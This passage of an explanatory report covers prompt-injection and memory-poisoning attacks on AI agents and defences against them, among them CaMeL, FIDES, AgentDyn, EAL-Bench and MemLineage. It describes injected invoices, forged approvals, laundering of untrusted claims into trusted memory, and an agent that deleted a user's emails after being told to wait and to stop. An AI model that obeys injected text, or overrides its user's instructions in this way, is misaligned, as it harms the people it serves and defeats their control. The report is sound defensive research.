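| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.9% | 3.0% |

These rates probably make the models look more secure than they are. Li and colleagues think developers have trained recent models on the standard attack, which has circulated for years. They also describe their own attacks as relatively weak against the latest models and say that finding stronger ones is an open problem.

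Whether a 2% attack success rate is low depends on what the agent can do. If an attacker can send many different emails and each has a 2.1% chance of success, about one in 48 will work. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a defence that stops 99% of attacks fails by the standards of application security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

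### Why a learned preference is not a reference monitor

A trained preference meets none of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. It is not tamper-proof, because the model works out which instruction to follow from a string that includes the attacker's text. It does not always run, because nothing makes the model apply this preference as a separate step before each tool call. And it is spread over billions of numerical weights, too many for anyone to analyse completely.

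Bhattarai and Vu offer a definition with similar requirements. A system separates commands from data if, before anything runs, it classifies each text by the channel it came through, and if it never lets text classified as data trigger an operation reserved for commands. They compare this with a processor, which checks a piece of memory's permissions, rather than its contents, to determine whether it may run as a program.

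They also offer a theorem that if a system separates commands from data by content alone, some text will make the model treat data as a command "with non-zero probability". Their proof is only a sketch, and it assumes that some wording must get past any learned boundary because the attacker can write anything the model can read. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because a model that picks its words at random from a list of likely ones may have a tiny chance of producing almost any output. The theorem could therefore hold for a model that treated data as a command once in a trillion attempts, which would be safe enough for most companies.

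The better argument is that testers can measure how often the attacks they have tried succeed against a model, but they cannot calculate the rate for attacks nobody has thought of. Anderson made the same point about computers that testers had failed to break into. It applies equally to a second model that screens the text for attacks, since that model also has to evaluate the attacker's words.

Better training would not stop an attack that contains no orders. Suppose the swindler's email is just an ordinary invoice with account 4471 on it. A model that ranks its sources perfectly will treat the account number as information, as it was trained to, and then use it to pay the swindler.

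### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them and shows the privileged model only the names of the variables that hold untrusted text. For the invoice, the steps might be as follows.

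1. The privileged model asks for this morning's email from the printing firm. The controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for the account number in $VAR1. The controller shows the email to the quarantined model and stores its answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks for a payment of $1,800 to $VAR2. The controller fills in the number and calls the payment tool.

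If the email also contains an order to forward the payroll file, the quarantined model may try to obey but has no means of doing so, and the privileged model never sees the order. Willison let the privileged model see the quarantined model's answer only when it comes from a fixed list. If the quarantined model has to classify an email as "invoice" or "other", the controller can check that the answer is one of those words and pass it on.

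He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also bypass the software by persuading the user to copy text from one place to another.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a more basic gap, which Willison acknowledged. The pattern protects the choice of tools but not the values passed to them. If the email leads the quarantined model to return 4471, the privileged model will request a payment to $VAR2 without access to its contents.

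Their own system, CaMeL, closes this gap by tracking where values come from. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. The interpreter records which values derive from which others, including that $VAR2 came from an email. A policy can then allow payments to trusted account numbers and require the user's approval for any other. CaMeL's designers concede that someone has to write and maintain these policies, and that users who are asked too often may start approving everything.

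### How FIDES hides untrusted text

FIDES, developed by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, also tracks where values come from, but its model chooses one step at a time instead of writing a complete program in advance. Every piece of data has an integrity label, which is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read the data.

When the agent combines data, FIDES combines the labels using Denning's lattice rules, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, the combined confidentiality label allows only Bob and Carol to read a text based on both. A model's answer gets the combined label of everything in its context.

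A single email in the context would therefore make all later calls untrusted. To prevent this, FIDES examines each tool result before the model sees it. If a field is less trusted than the current context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The other fields stay visible. The model can pass the variable on unread or call a tool named query_llm. This tool sends the variable's contents and a question to a quarantined model, then stores the answer in another variable with the appropriate label. If the model needs to see the text itself, it can inspect the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted.

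FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to "yes" or "no", or to a short list of options. The label then records how much the answer could contain. A policy may allow an untrusted "yes" where it would block untrusted text, because a yes-or-no answer can't contain an instruction. Whoever wrote the email may still control which answer the model gives.

### What FIDES checks before a call

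FIDES labels a tool call separately from its arguments. In the invoice example, the model decides to make a payment because the employee asked for one, before it has seen any untrusted text, so the call is trusted. The account number comes from the email, so that argument is untrusted. Let ℓ₀ be the integrity label of the call and ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ the labels of its arguments. The strict policy for consequential actions permits the call only if

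ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T,

where ⊔ combines labels. This means that the call and every argument must be trusted. A separate policy for confidentiality permits a message only if everyone who will receive it may read its contents.

Costa and colleagues used a looser rule in their tests. For payments, they required only ℓ₀ = T and ignored the labels of the arguments. Under this rule, FIDES would have the same gap as the two-model pattern and would send the money to account 4471.

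The strict policy would stop that payment, but it would also stop a legitimate one if the agent took the account number from the email. FIDES can handle this with a separate rule for each argument. The company could require the account number to come from the supplier register and accept an amount from the email up to a set limit. The table compares these designs on three versions of the email.

| Contents of the email | Trained model with no gate | FIDES, payment rule used in the tests | FIDES, account must come from the register |
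|---|---|---|---|
| Honest invoice | Pays 5520 | Pays 5520 | Pays 5520 after looking it up |
| Invoice with a false account number | Probably pays 4471 | Pays 4471 | Never pays 4471 |
| Invoice with an order to pay 4471 as well | Usually ignores the order | The order stays hidden from the planning model | The order stays hidden, and the rule would refuse 4471 |

A false amount below the limit could still get through in all three designs. To prevent that, the policy would have to compare the amount with a purchase order.

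### What FIDES guarantees

Costa and colleagues show that label tracking of this kind can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, which rules out direct copying of secrets into public places. Let g be the combined effect of the agent's steps on the stored data. For any two sets of stored data d₁ and d₂ with the same public contents, the public contents must still match after those steps:

d₁ =ₗ d₂ ⇒ g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

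Here =ₗ means "has the same public contents as". If the agent copies a salary to a public page, two databases that differ only in that salary would produce different pages, so the steps violate the condition. But suppose the agent posts "Meeting at noon" only if the salary is above $100,000. The posting step has the same effect whatever the salary is, so it satisfies the condition, even though an observer who knows the rule learns something about the salary.

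A stronger property, noninterference, would also rule out the second kind of leak. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could take almost no public action.

Untrusted data can influence actions in a similarly indirect way. In one worked example, the user asks the agent to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. FIDES hides the text of the messages from the model, but not the number of messages. Anyone who can post messages can therefore affect which channel Alice joins.

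The guarantee also depends on FIDES's assumption that the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. FIDES would not protect against a poisoned tool description, or against a link that fills in the user's prompt.

### What FIDES scored

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. The attack placed instructions in data the agent would read and named the tools it should call. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers reviewed such cases by hand and excluded, for instance, a Slack invitation that the policy had blocked before it took effect.

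This result comes from FIDES's policies. When the researchers turned off the policies and kept only the hiding, 21 attacks succeeded, because the model sometimes inspected untrusted variables and followed the instructions in them. The policies also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, but it completed far fewer tasks. The table gives the share of tasks completed with OpenAI's o1 model when there was no attack.

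| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| FIDES with policies | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

The paper emphasizes that FIDES with o1 completed more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same policies, by 16 percentage points on average. The first row matters more to a company that now uses an unprotected agent. Switching to FIDES would lower its task completion rate by about 40 percentage points in banking and 33 in Slack, but only about 6 in office work. Many of the banking failures were by design, because the tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file it read.

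The security result also has limits. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks targeted it. This tested whether FIDES enforces correct labels, but a company has to assign labels without knowing where attackers will write. The attack also tried to trigger additional tool calls, so the tests provide little evidence about a bill that looks honest but has the wrong account number. Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that changed only the agent's wording, such as one that made it recommend a hotel as "incredibly gorgeous". FIDES does not prevent those attacks, although it can mark the recommendation as untrusted when showing it to the user.

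### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

The main objection to hiding text from the planning model is that many tasks cannot be planned without it. Costa and colleagues define the difference formally. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve a task when the stored data are d. The task is data independent if

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅,

where the intersection covers all the data the agent might encounter. In other words, at least one sequence of actions works in every case. "Send my last three emails to Bob" is data independent, because the agent can forward them unread. "Create a calendar event if one of these emails asks for a meeting" is data dependent, because the right actions differ from one inbox to another. FIDES can handle the second task with a yes-or-no question to the quarantined model, if the policy accepts the answer. The researchers left such restricted answers out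 of their tests, since few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

Li and colleagues argue that AgentDojo makes isolating designs look better than they are. By their count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. The percentages in the FIDES paper imply that about 20 are data dependent. The counts probably differ because a condition that the agent can foresee makes a task data dependent without requiring a new plan.

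Every task in their own benchmark, AgentDyn, requires the agent to adapt its plan and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. In its simulated bank, for example, a transfer above $500 triggers a request to verify the account with a one-time password, which arrives by email. An agent paying the $1,800 invoice would have to follow that instruction, even though it came from a tool result. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's.

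The table shows results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Meta trained to follow the user's instructions over any in outside text.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
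| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here because it completed no tasks, including the attacker's. Li and colleagues attribute this to its fixed program, which has no step for an unforeseen password request. Tool Filter chooses a set of tools at the start and often removes ones the agent needs later. Progent adjusts the agent's permissions as it works, but with more than 30 tools its errors accumulated until it had blocked nearly everything useful. DRIFT, which some of the same researchers developed, also starts from a plan but can approve departures from it.

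They conclude that training may be the more practical defence. Meta SecAlign offers the best balance in the table, but about one attack in eleven still succeeded, even though the attacks were fairly weak. That rate may be tolerable for an agent that drafts replies for a person to check, but it is too high for one that makes payments by itself.

### Replies to the AgentDyn results

The tests left out one of CaMeL's safeguards, which is asking the user for confirmation when a value is untrusted. Li and colleagues instructed the agents to complete all tasks without asking, because the agents otherwise kept stopping. But a user's approval would not have added a missing step to a fixed program, so the omission explains at most part of the zero result.

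The zero may also partly reflect policies that nobody had written. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark, did not run CaMeL on the AgentDyn tasks because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each simulated environment. Even if missing policies explain part of the zero, writing them would be a burden for any company that had to do it.

*AutoDojo* also sorts the 60 tasks by what the user's request leaves open. It classes 12 as leaving the action open, 30 as leaving only a parameter open, and 18 as fully specified. If these categories are right, the user has already settled what the agent should achieve in 48 of the 60 tasks. In those, the agent may still meet unexpected obstacles, such as a password request, but it doesn't need to take its goal from an outsider's text.

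Designs that choose one step at a time should handle such obstacles better. Li and colleagues did not test FIDES, but it could probably handle the bank's password request. If the company labels the bank's responses as trusted, the main model can read the request and look for the email. FIDES would hide the email's text, let the quarantined model extract the password, and pass it to the bank without the main model seeing it. A forged email would only make the verification fail. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agent revise its plan. It uses references to untrusted memory and releases exact values that a user or other verifier has confirmed.

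The hardest cases arise when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in someone else's text. In one AgentDyn scenario, an email from John contains the instructions, which concern a software project. The planning model must read them to act on them, so a design can't hide them from it. Li and colleagues suggest that agents should use common knowledge about sources, for instance that an official address is more credible than a personal one. But a sender can forge an email address, so the address counts as evidence only if the mail server has authenticated it. Costa and colleagues mention this check as a possible basis for labels. With authentication in place, the system could accept instructions from John's account, but only for changes he is allowed to make to that project.

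## How does an agent's memory come to hold permissions nobody gave?

John may have permission to change a project today, but his manager may narrow that permission next month, and an agent still working with him then has to follow the new limits. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so a long-running agent cannot reread its whole history before each action. It relies on summaries and notes that a model has written. Mistakes in these can remove a restriction or create a permission, even if nobody is attacking the agent.

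### The agent that deleted its owner's email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The agent began deleting messages anyway. She typed "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW" on her phone, but it carried on until she ran to the computer that hosted it.

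Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reported the same events for Fortune and added that the arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reported that it deleted more than 200 emails.

Yue blamed compaction. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the agent's software asks a model to summarize it, discards the original and continues from the summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she believed the summary had left out her instruction. This was her own diagnosis, however, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted some instructions for the agent to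 "be proactive" and may have missed others.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation in *Lost in Context Compaction* by recreating the case with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. One summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, which may explain why the reminder did not always work.

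### Why summaries drop restrictions

In broader tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Most of the models they tested were fairly small, but *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in stronger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules, which barred them from copying it, using the internet, or deriving their version from the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these rules, and the tenth omitted about two.

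Salle and colleagues also examined real sessions between programmers and coding agents, and found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover its goal and progress from its saved files, but a rule such as "ask me first" may exist only in the conversation. More frequent compaction had little effect on how well the strongest models completed their tasks, so a company that checks only finished work may not notice that the rules were lost.

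Models also tend to neglect instructions in very long conversations, but *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this from compaction, which deletes the instruction. Wang and colleagues preserved over 90% of restrictions by keeping them in a separate list and attaching it to every summary. A stronger remedy is to enforce restrictions outside the text. If Yue had given the agent a login that could read email but not delete it, no summary could have changed the login's permissions.

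### Changing permissions and a hidden ledger

Memory can also add permissions. Cerruti and colleagues built EAL-Bench, a benchmark that measures how well an agent's memory tracks changing permissions. One model, the writer, reads an organisation's messages and maintains a memory of who may do what. Another, the executor, sees only that memory and a request, not the original messages, and decides whether to carry out the request. A ledger hidden from both models replays the genuine approvals, changes and revocations to determine what is actually permitted. The benchmark covers procurement, cybersecurity and finance, and the researchers tested seven models as writers and two as executors.

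The example of the caterer whose permission grew to include reception refreshments comes from this benchmark. After the writer copies the wrong category into memory, the benchmark makes two $6,000 requests that differ only in category. The ledger permits the order for lunches and denies the one for reception refreshments.

Cerruti and colleagues separate the writer's mistake from the executor's action. Let S be the true state of the permissions, M the memory and a the requested action. A(S, a) is 1 if the ledger permits the action and 0 if it does not, and A_M(M, a) does the same for the memory. Then

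F = 1 if A(S, a) = 0 and A_M(M, a) = 1
G = 1 if the executor carries out a

and both are otherwise 0. False authority has formed when F = 1, and it has propagated when G = 1 as well. In the caterer's case, formation occurs when the writer adds reception refreshments to the permission, and propagation when the executor places the order.

The table gives the percentage of unauthorized requests that the executors carried out. A writer either produced the memory once from the full history or updated it repeatedly, using only the previous memory and the latest batch of messages. The structured records had fixed fields such as the approver, the limit and the expiry date.

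| Memory | Procurement | Cybersecurity | Finance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Free text, updated | 16.5% | 6.1% | 22.0% | 14.9% |
| Structured records, written once | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Structured records, updated | 26.6% | 10.5% | 45.9% | 27.7% |

Updating did far more damage than the choice of format. A writer that updates a memory starts from its earlier mistakes and cannot check them against the original messages. In another procurement test, 97% to 98% of incorrect memories were still incorrect after the next update. The fixed fields gave no protection because the writer filled them in itself.

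To find out how much the executor contributed, Cerruti and colleagues corrected memories that contained false authority and replayed the same requests. Executors carried out the unauthorized action in 99.0% of trials with the faulty memory, but in only 1 of 390 with the corrected one. Both executors had also made no mistakes with accurate memories in an entry test. Replacing one executor with the other changed the rate of unauthorized actions by less than a percentage point in each domain.

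A more careful executor would have had little evidence of a problem, because the memory showed an ordinary, valid permission. A payment gate that used this memory as its record r would make the same mistake. Giving the executor the full history instead does not reliably solve the problem. In cybersecurity, executors that read all the original messages carried out 33.6% of unauthorized requests.

These rates do not show how often such failures happen in real companies, because the researchers wrote the cases with help from Claude Opus 4.8 and deliberately made them difficult. The comparison between faulty and corrected memories is more informative, since nothing else differed.

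### Misread messages and failed updates

Most failures in procurement and finance began when somebody who couldn't grant permissions repeated an old or incorrect one. In one case, a buyer could purchase computing and storage credits for up to $9,500. Messages from the purchasing system then reported that a data migration had imported the original limit of $18,000. The writer raised the limit in its memory to $18,000 and added managed support. The executor then placed two orders that the real permission did not cover.

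Cerruti and colleagues tested this cause with generated histories that differed only in how often later messages repeated a superseded permission. The memory wrongly authorized 0.5% of the unauthorized requests with no repetitions, 17.5% with two, and 13.4% with four, so two repetitions were evidently enough to cause the problem and four did not make it worse.

Cybersecurity failures usually occurred instead because the memory software rejected an update. A security officer would send a signed list that replaced all earlier permissions, but the writer's update to record it was too long or did not fit the required format. After two failed attempts, the software kept the old memory, including permissions the officer had just revoked. In one case, the executor installed a patch on a machine after the officer had withdrawn permission to do so.

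The two causes need different remedies. The next table shows the results of changing how the writers maintained structured records. Its last two columns combine all requests, so domains with more requests count for more, which is why the first row has 23.5% here and 27.7% in the earlier table.

| Method | Unauthorized, procurement | Unauthorized, cybersecurity | Unauthorized, finance | Unauthorized, all | Legitimate, all |
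|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updates | 26.6% | 10.5% | 45.9% | 23.5% | 93.1% |
| Instruction to the writer | 8.5% | 20.4% | 11.8% | 15.0% | 89.1% |
| Source filtering | 7.0% | 10.5% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 53.2% |
| Log of changes | 9.2% | 11.6% | 4.9% | 9.3% | 68.6% |
| Periodic rebuilding | 5.6% | 6.6% | 0.7% | 4.9% | 95.2% |

The instruction required writers to record only permissions that an authorized approver had granted. It helped against misread messages, but in cybersecurity it nearly doubled the rate of unauthorized actions, because more updates failed. The researchers could not explain why. Giving the writers twice as much room worked much better in cybersecurity. In a smaller test with four writers and no added instruction, it cut the rate of unauthorized actions from 12.5% to 1.6%.

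Source filtering applies the principle that authority must come from an entitled source, using ordinary code to delete any permission record that cites a person or system without the power to grant permissions. It blocked nearly half of all legitimate actions because writers often cited a colleague's message alongside the real approval, and the filter then deleted the whole record. In procurement, the share of legitimate requests that went through fell from 96.2% to 12.8%. The filter also did not prevent the cybersecurity failures, because the outdated permissions had come from the right officer and a correct source does not show whether a permission is still in force.

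With a log of changes, the model only has to report what each batch of messages changed, and ordinary code applies those changes. If the model misses an approval, legitimate work stops, and if it misses a revocation, the old permission remains.

Periodic rebuilding had the best results. After every third batch of messages, the writer discarded its memory and wrote a new one from the full history. It had to read 1.2 to 3.0 times as much text, depending on the domain, and the extra reading grows as the history gets longer.

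The results also depend on when the memory is rebuilt. The finance histories ended with a rebuild, which made the method look especially good. In a single run on the longer procurement histories, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1% when it came two updates earlier. A company cannot predict when such messages will arrive, but if it has kept the original messages, it could rebuild the relevant part of the memory just before a large payment.

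### When an agent reads its own log

Agents usually keep a log of what they have done, and the writer may read that log too. To test the effect, Cerruti and colleagues added a line recording the executor's decision to the history after each request. In a control, they added the same number of notices with no useful content. After three rounds, the writers had created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 in the control that cited only the empty notices.

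Even a refusal could turn into a permission. In one case, the executor declined to place an unauthorized $5,700 order for coffee service and referred it to a person for approval. After the log recorded the referral, the writer created an active permission for exactly that buyer, supplier and amount.

The rate of unauthorized actions was only 2.7 percentage points above the control, but the rate of legitimate actions was 14.3 points below it. In cybersecurity, genuine permissions disappeared from memory as the log grew, though the researchers did not trace which lines caused this. The instruction to record only real approvals cut permissions based on the agent's own log by 91% but did not restore the lost legitimate actions.

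### One claim from two sources

EAL-Bench tracks permissions as they change. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to the source of a single claim. Suppose a user tells an agent that she lives in Seattle. The agent may then update her profile, but it should not if it has only somebody else's report. If it stores "The user lives in Seattle" in both cases, it can no longer tell them apart. The researchers call this authority collapse.

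The AuthMem-Bench benchmark has 350 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the same claim comes once from the user and once from a source that cannot authorize the later action. The tests covered seven models, each with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from existing products. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one claim gained authority that its source did not have. In the other combination, the model stored none of the claims from unauthorized sources, so none could gain authority.

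On average, 17.8% of claims from unauthorized sources gained authority. This share looks low because the writers left out 74.0% of those claims. About two-thirds of the claims they stored gained authority. Telling writers to keep the claim raised the share of all claims that gained authority to 55.8%. Also telling them to preserve who had made the claim and whether the user had endorsed it lowered the share to 9.9%.

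Zhan and colleagues then gave the seven models memories without a source and asked them to perform tasks. The models took the unauthorized action in 50.3% of cases and the corresponding authorized action in 49.4%. The rates were almost equal because the stored sentences were identical. Adding the source to the sentence only reduced unauthorized actions to 40.5%. Adding a separate label that correctly stated the claim's authority reduced them to 5.8%, although GPT-5.4 mini still took the unauthorized action in 33.1% of cases. Such a label works only if the model follows it, unlike a gate that blocks the call.

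A complete system needs a way to assign those labels. The researchers had a model identify the message behind each memory, then used a fixed rule to turn that message's role into a label. Unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while successful legitimate ones went from 139 to 140. Labels could not have prevented most of the legitimate failures, because the writer had dropped the fact or the acting model had made some other mistake. Dropped claims also made the unlabeled system look safer than it was. All 59 of its unauthorized actions came from the 139 cases where the claim had survived in memory, a rate of 42.4%.

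The result is encouraging for honest mistakes. It is weaker evidence about deliberate laundering, because an attacker could try to mislead the model that picks the supporting message.

### How hearsay becomes a fact

An agent can also leave out a person's uncertainty when it stores what they said. If a colleague writes, "I think Finance has approved account 4471", the agent might store "Finance has approved account 4471".

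*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn conversations into stored facts. Given a casual remark that a user named Alice had been promoted, both recorded it as fact that she had administrator access. A simpler store that saved the original words kept only the remark. The difference comes from having a model rewrite the text, and it persisted across the four models Kwon tried in mem0.

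True statements can cause the same problem once they are out of date. In another test, Alice had been an administrator but had lost that access. When the conversation mentioned the change, both products updated their records, and the agent granted none of the requests that exceeded her real access. When the change happened elsewhere, both products kept the old fact with no sign that it might be out of date, and the agent granted 69% of such requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

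Kwon also tested different wordings of the false claim on five models. With "Alice's clearance is admin", all five granted 81% of requests, a rate that was due to the mix of requests and not to any caution by the models. Attributing the claim to a "system of record" made no difference. Changing it to "probably an admin" cut the rate to between 0% and 40%, but "reportedly an admin" had almost no effect on most models. The decision depended on how certain the sentence sounded, which the gate's formula does not allow.

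Most of these models were old or small by late 2026. GPT-5.4, which Kwon tested separately, granted only 5% of requests when the claim was hearsay. But even a model that handles doubtful wording well can't respond to a "probably" that the memory product has already removed.

Warnings added afterwards worked poorly. Models often ignored the label "unverified", and an instruction to distrust the memory made them refer every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. Telling the memory writer to preserve expressions of doubt worked better, cutting wrongly granted requests from 45% to 10%, though it would not stop someone who states a lie confidently.

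The most effective remedy was to give the agent a second source, a company directory where it could look up Alice's access. With the directory, the three models that Kwon tested made every decision correctly. The scenarios were few and invented, and the directory was always right, so the test shows only that a reliable second source can correct a bad memory. For the invoice agent, the supplier register can be that source.

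## How can memory keep authority tied to origin?

A supplier register can correct a false memory about account 4471, but most of what an agent remembers can't be checked against a register. For those memories, the system can record where each one came from and use that record to limit the actions the memory can lead to. An attacker who cannot forge the record will try to make the system lose it.

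An attacker now needs very little access to get text into an agent's memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) ranks published attacks by what the attacker must control. The most demanding attack requires permission to write to the agent's document store. Others require only a conversation with the agent or a file that the agent takes in. In the least demanding, the attacker never contacts the agent and only edits a web page that the agent later reads. In several of these attacks, the agent writes the harmful entry itself, so a record of who wrote it would list the agent as the author.

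### Three ways to lose the outsider

Louck identifies three ways to launder authority in a language-model agent, each of which erases the record that an item came from an untrusted source. Suppose an outsider writes in an email that Finance has approved payments to account 4471.

The agent may summarize the email by writing "Account 4471 is approved for payments" in its notes, and the memory software records the agent as the author. That record is accurate, but it doesn't show that the claim came from the outsider.

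A trusted tool may repeat the email. For example, the agent may send the text to the company's translation service and receive the translation over an authenticated connection. A system that checks only the connection stores the sentence with the company tool as its source.

The outsider may also plant copies of the claim by sending it in an invoice, repeating it in a reminder and putting it on a web page. If the memory software accepts a fact once several items agree on it, it will count his three copies as agreement.

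Information easily loses its source when it is summarized. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), small open models wrote memories without instructions to track sources. In simulated banking, travel and office tasks, 95.8% to 100% of the memories presented outside text as the user's own history, an established procedure or a confirmation. Ordinary code can lose the source even before a model writes anything. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested nine coding agents with a text that posed as the user's approval. Five of the agents turn the conversation into plain text before summarizing it, and their summaries attributed the approval to the user in 87% to 100% of runs. This never happened in the four that keep each speaker's role in a separate field.

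An agent that acts on the laundered note may then write down what it did, which creates more notes. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, therefore measures separately how long the original entry stays in use and how often the agent writes the false content into new or existing entries. Deleting the original leaves those later entries in place.

### A chain of custody for notes

*MemLineage* describes a system that records the origin of each memory entry. When the agent saves an entry, the system stores the writer's identity, a hash of the original data and a hash of the text the model was working from. It also lists the earlier entries that influenced the new one, called its parents, and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1. The whole record is signed with the writer's key, so an intruder who changes an entry's trust level from "external" to "trusted" invalidates the signature.

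MemLineage also adds a hash of each entry to an append-only log, which lets an auditor confirm that an entry is in the log and makes unrecorded removal detectable. To delete an entry, the system keeps the old line and adds a new one that records the deletion.

When the agent retrieves a note, the system checks the signature and the log. If either check fails, it drops the note. Otherwise, it shows the note's trust level in a marker outside the text. Before a payment, a gate checks the memory entries that the payment's details rely on. If the account number derives from an outside email, the gate can refuse the payment, ask the user or have the agent try again without that entry. It can also replace the number with one from an approved source, such as a bill that the company's own bank connection supplied.

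Checking each detail separately lets an agent do more legitimate work than distrusting everything it has read. In 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted and untrusted information, a simpler check blocked every action because something untrusted was present. MemLineage's rule for checking each detail kept out all 13 of the attacker's values, and the agent still completed nine of the intended actions.

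### Why signatures stopped one attack in three

The developers used three families of attack to compare the full system with a version that had signatures and the log but no links between entries.

In one family of attacks, the attacker plants entries signed with a key that the system has not registered. Signatures alone are enough to stop these attacks, because the entries fail the signature check and the system drops them.

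In another case, the attacker sends text to the agent through a permitted route, such as a tool's result, an uploaded document or a message from another agent. The agent saves the text to memory and signs it with its own registered key. The signature is valid, and the agent later acts on the entry.

In the hardest family of attacks, the attacker puts only pieces of an instruction in outside documents, and the agent combines them into a harmful entry when it summarizes the documents. The agent's signature is again valid because the agent wrote the entry. Only the links show that the entry comes from an outsider's text. The full system stopped all three families.

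These tests followed a fixed script without a live model, so every attack either always worked or never did. They confirm that the parts work as designed but don't measure how often attacks succeed against real agents. In a small trial with live models, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the planted action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 2 of 10. Neither did so with MemLineage.

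### How strong a link must be

MemLineage has four trust levels, in which a higher number means less trust: 0 for trusted sources, 1 for notes based on them, 2 for notes based on untrusted text, and 3 for outside text itself. A note takes the highest number among its parents, but only parents whose link is stronger than a threshold τ count:

T(note) = max T(parent), over all parents with weight w > τ.

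If no link passes the threshold, the note gets level 0, "trusted".

Suppose the outsider's email passes through five rounds of summarizing, and a second model judges how much each version owes to the previous one. In one of the paper's examples, the first link has weight 0.9 and each later link has 70% of the weight before it:

wₖ = 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹

| Round k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
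| Weight of the link | 0.900 | 0.630 | 0.441 | 0.309 | 0.216 |

The email's label reaches the last note only if all five weights exceed the threshold τ. With τ = 0.30, the label survives four rounds and disappears in the fifth, where the weight is only 0.216. The system then treats the last note as trusted, and the payment to account 4471 goes through. Raising the threshold makes the system less cautious because it can drop more labels and so treat more notes as trusted.

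Any threshold below 0.216 would keep the label in this example. The paper recommends 0.10 or less for five rounds, but it reports tests of only 0.10 and 0.30, so 0.10 is the highest value that worked in testing, not a calculated limit. By the same formula, a threshold of 0.10 would keep the label through the seventh round (weight 0.106) and lose it in the eighth (0.074). If each weight were half the previous one instead of 70% of it, the fifth would be 0.056, and a threshold of 0.10 would lose the label by then. The 70% figure came from a script, not a real judge, so a company would have to measure its own rate.

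The judge also reads the attacker's text, which may persuade it to give a low score. MemLineage reduces this risk by presenting the text to the judge only as quoted data, but acknowledges that some risk remains.

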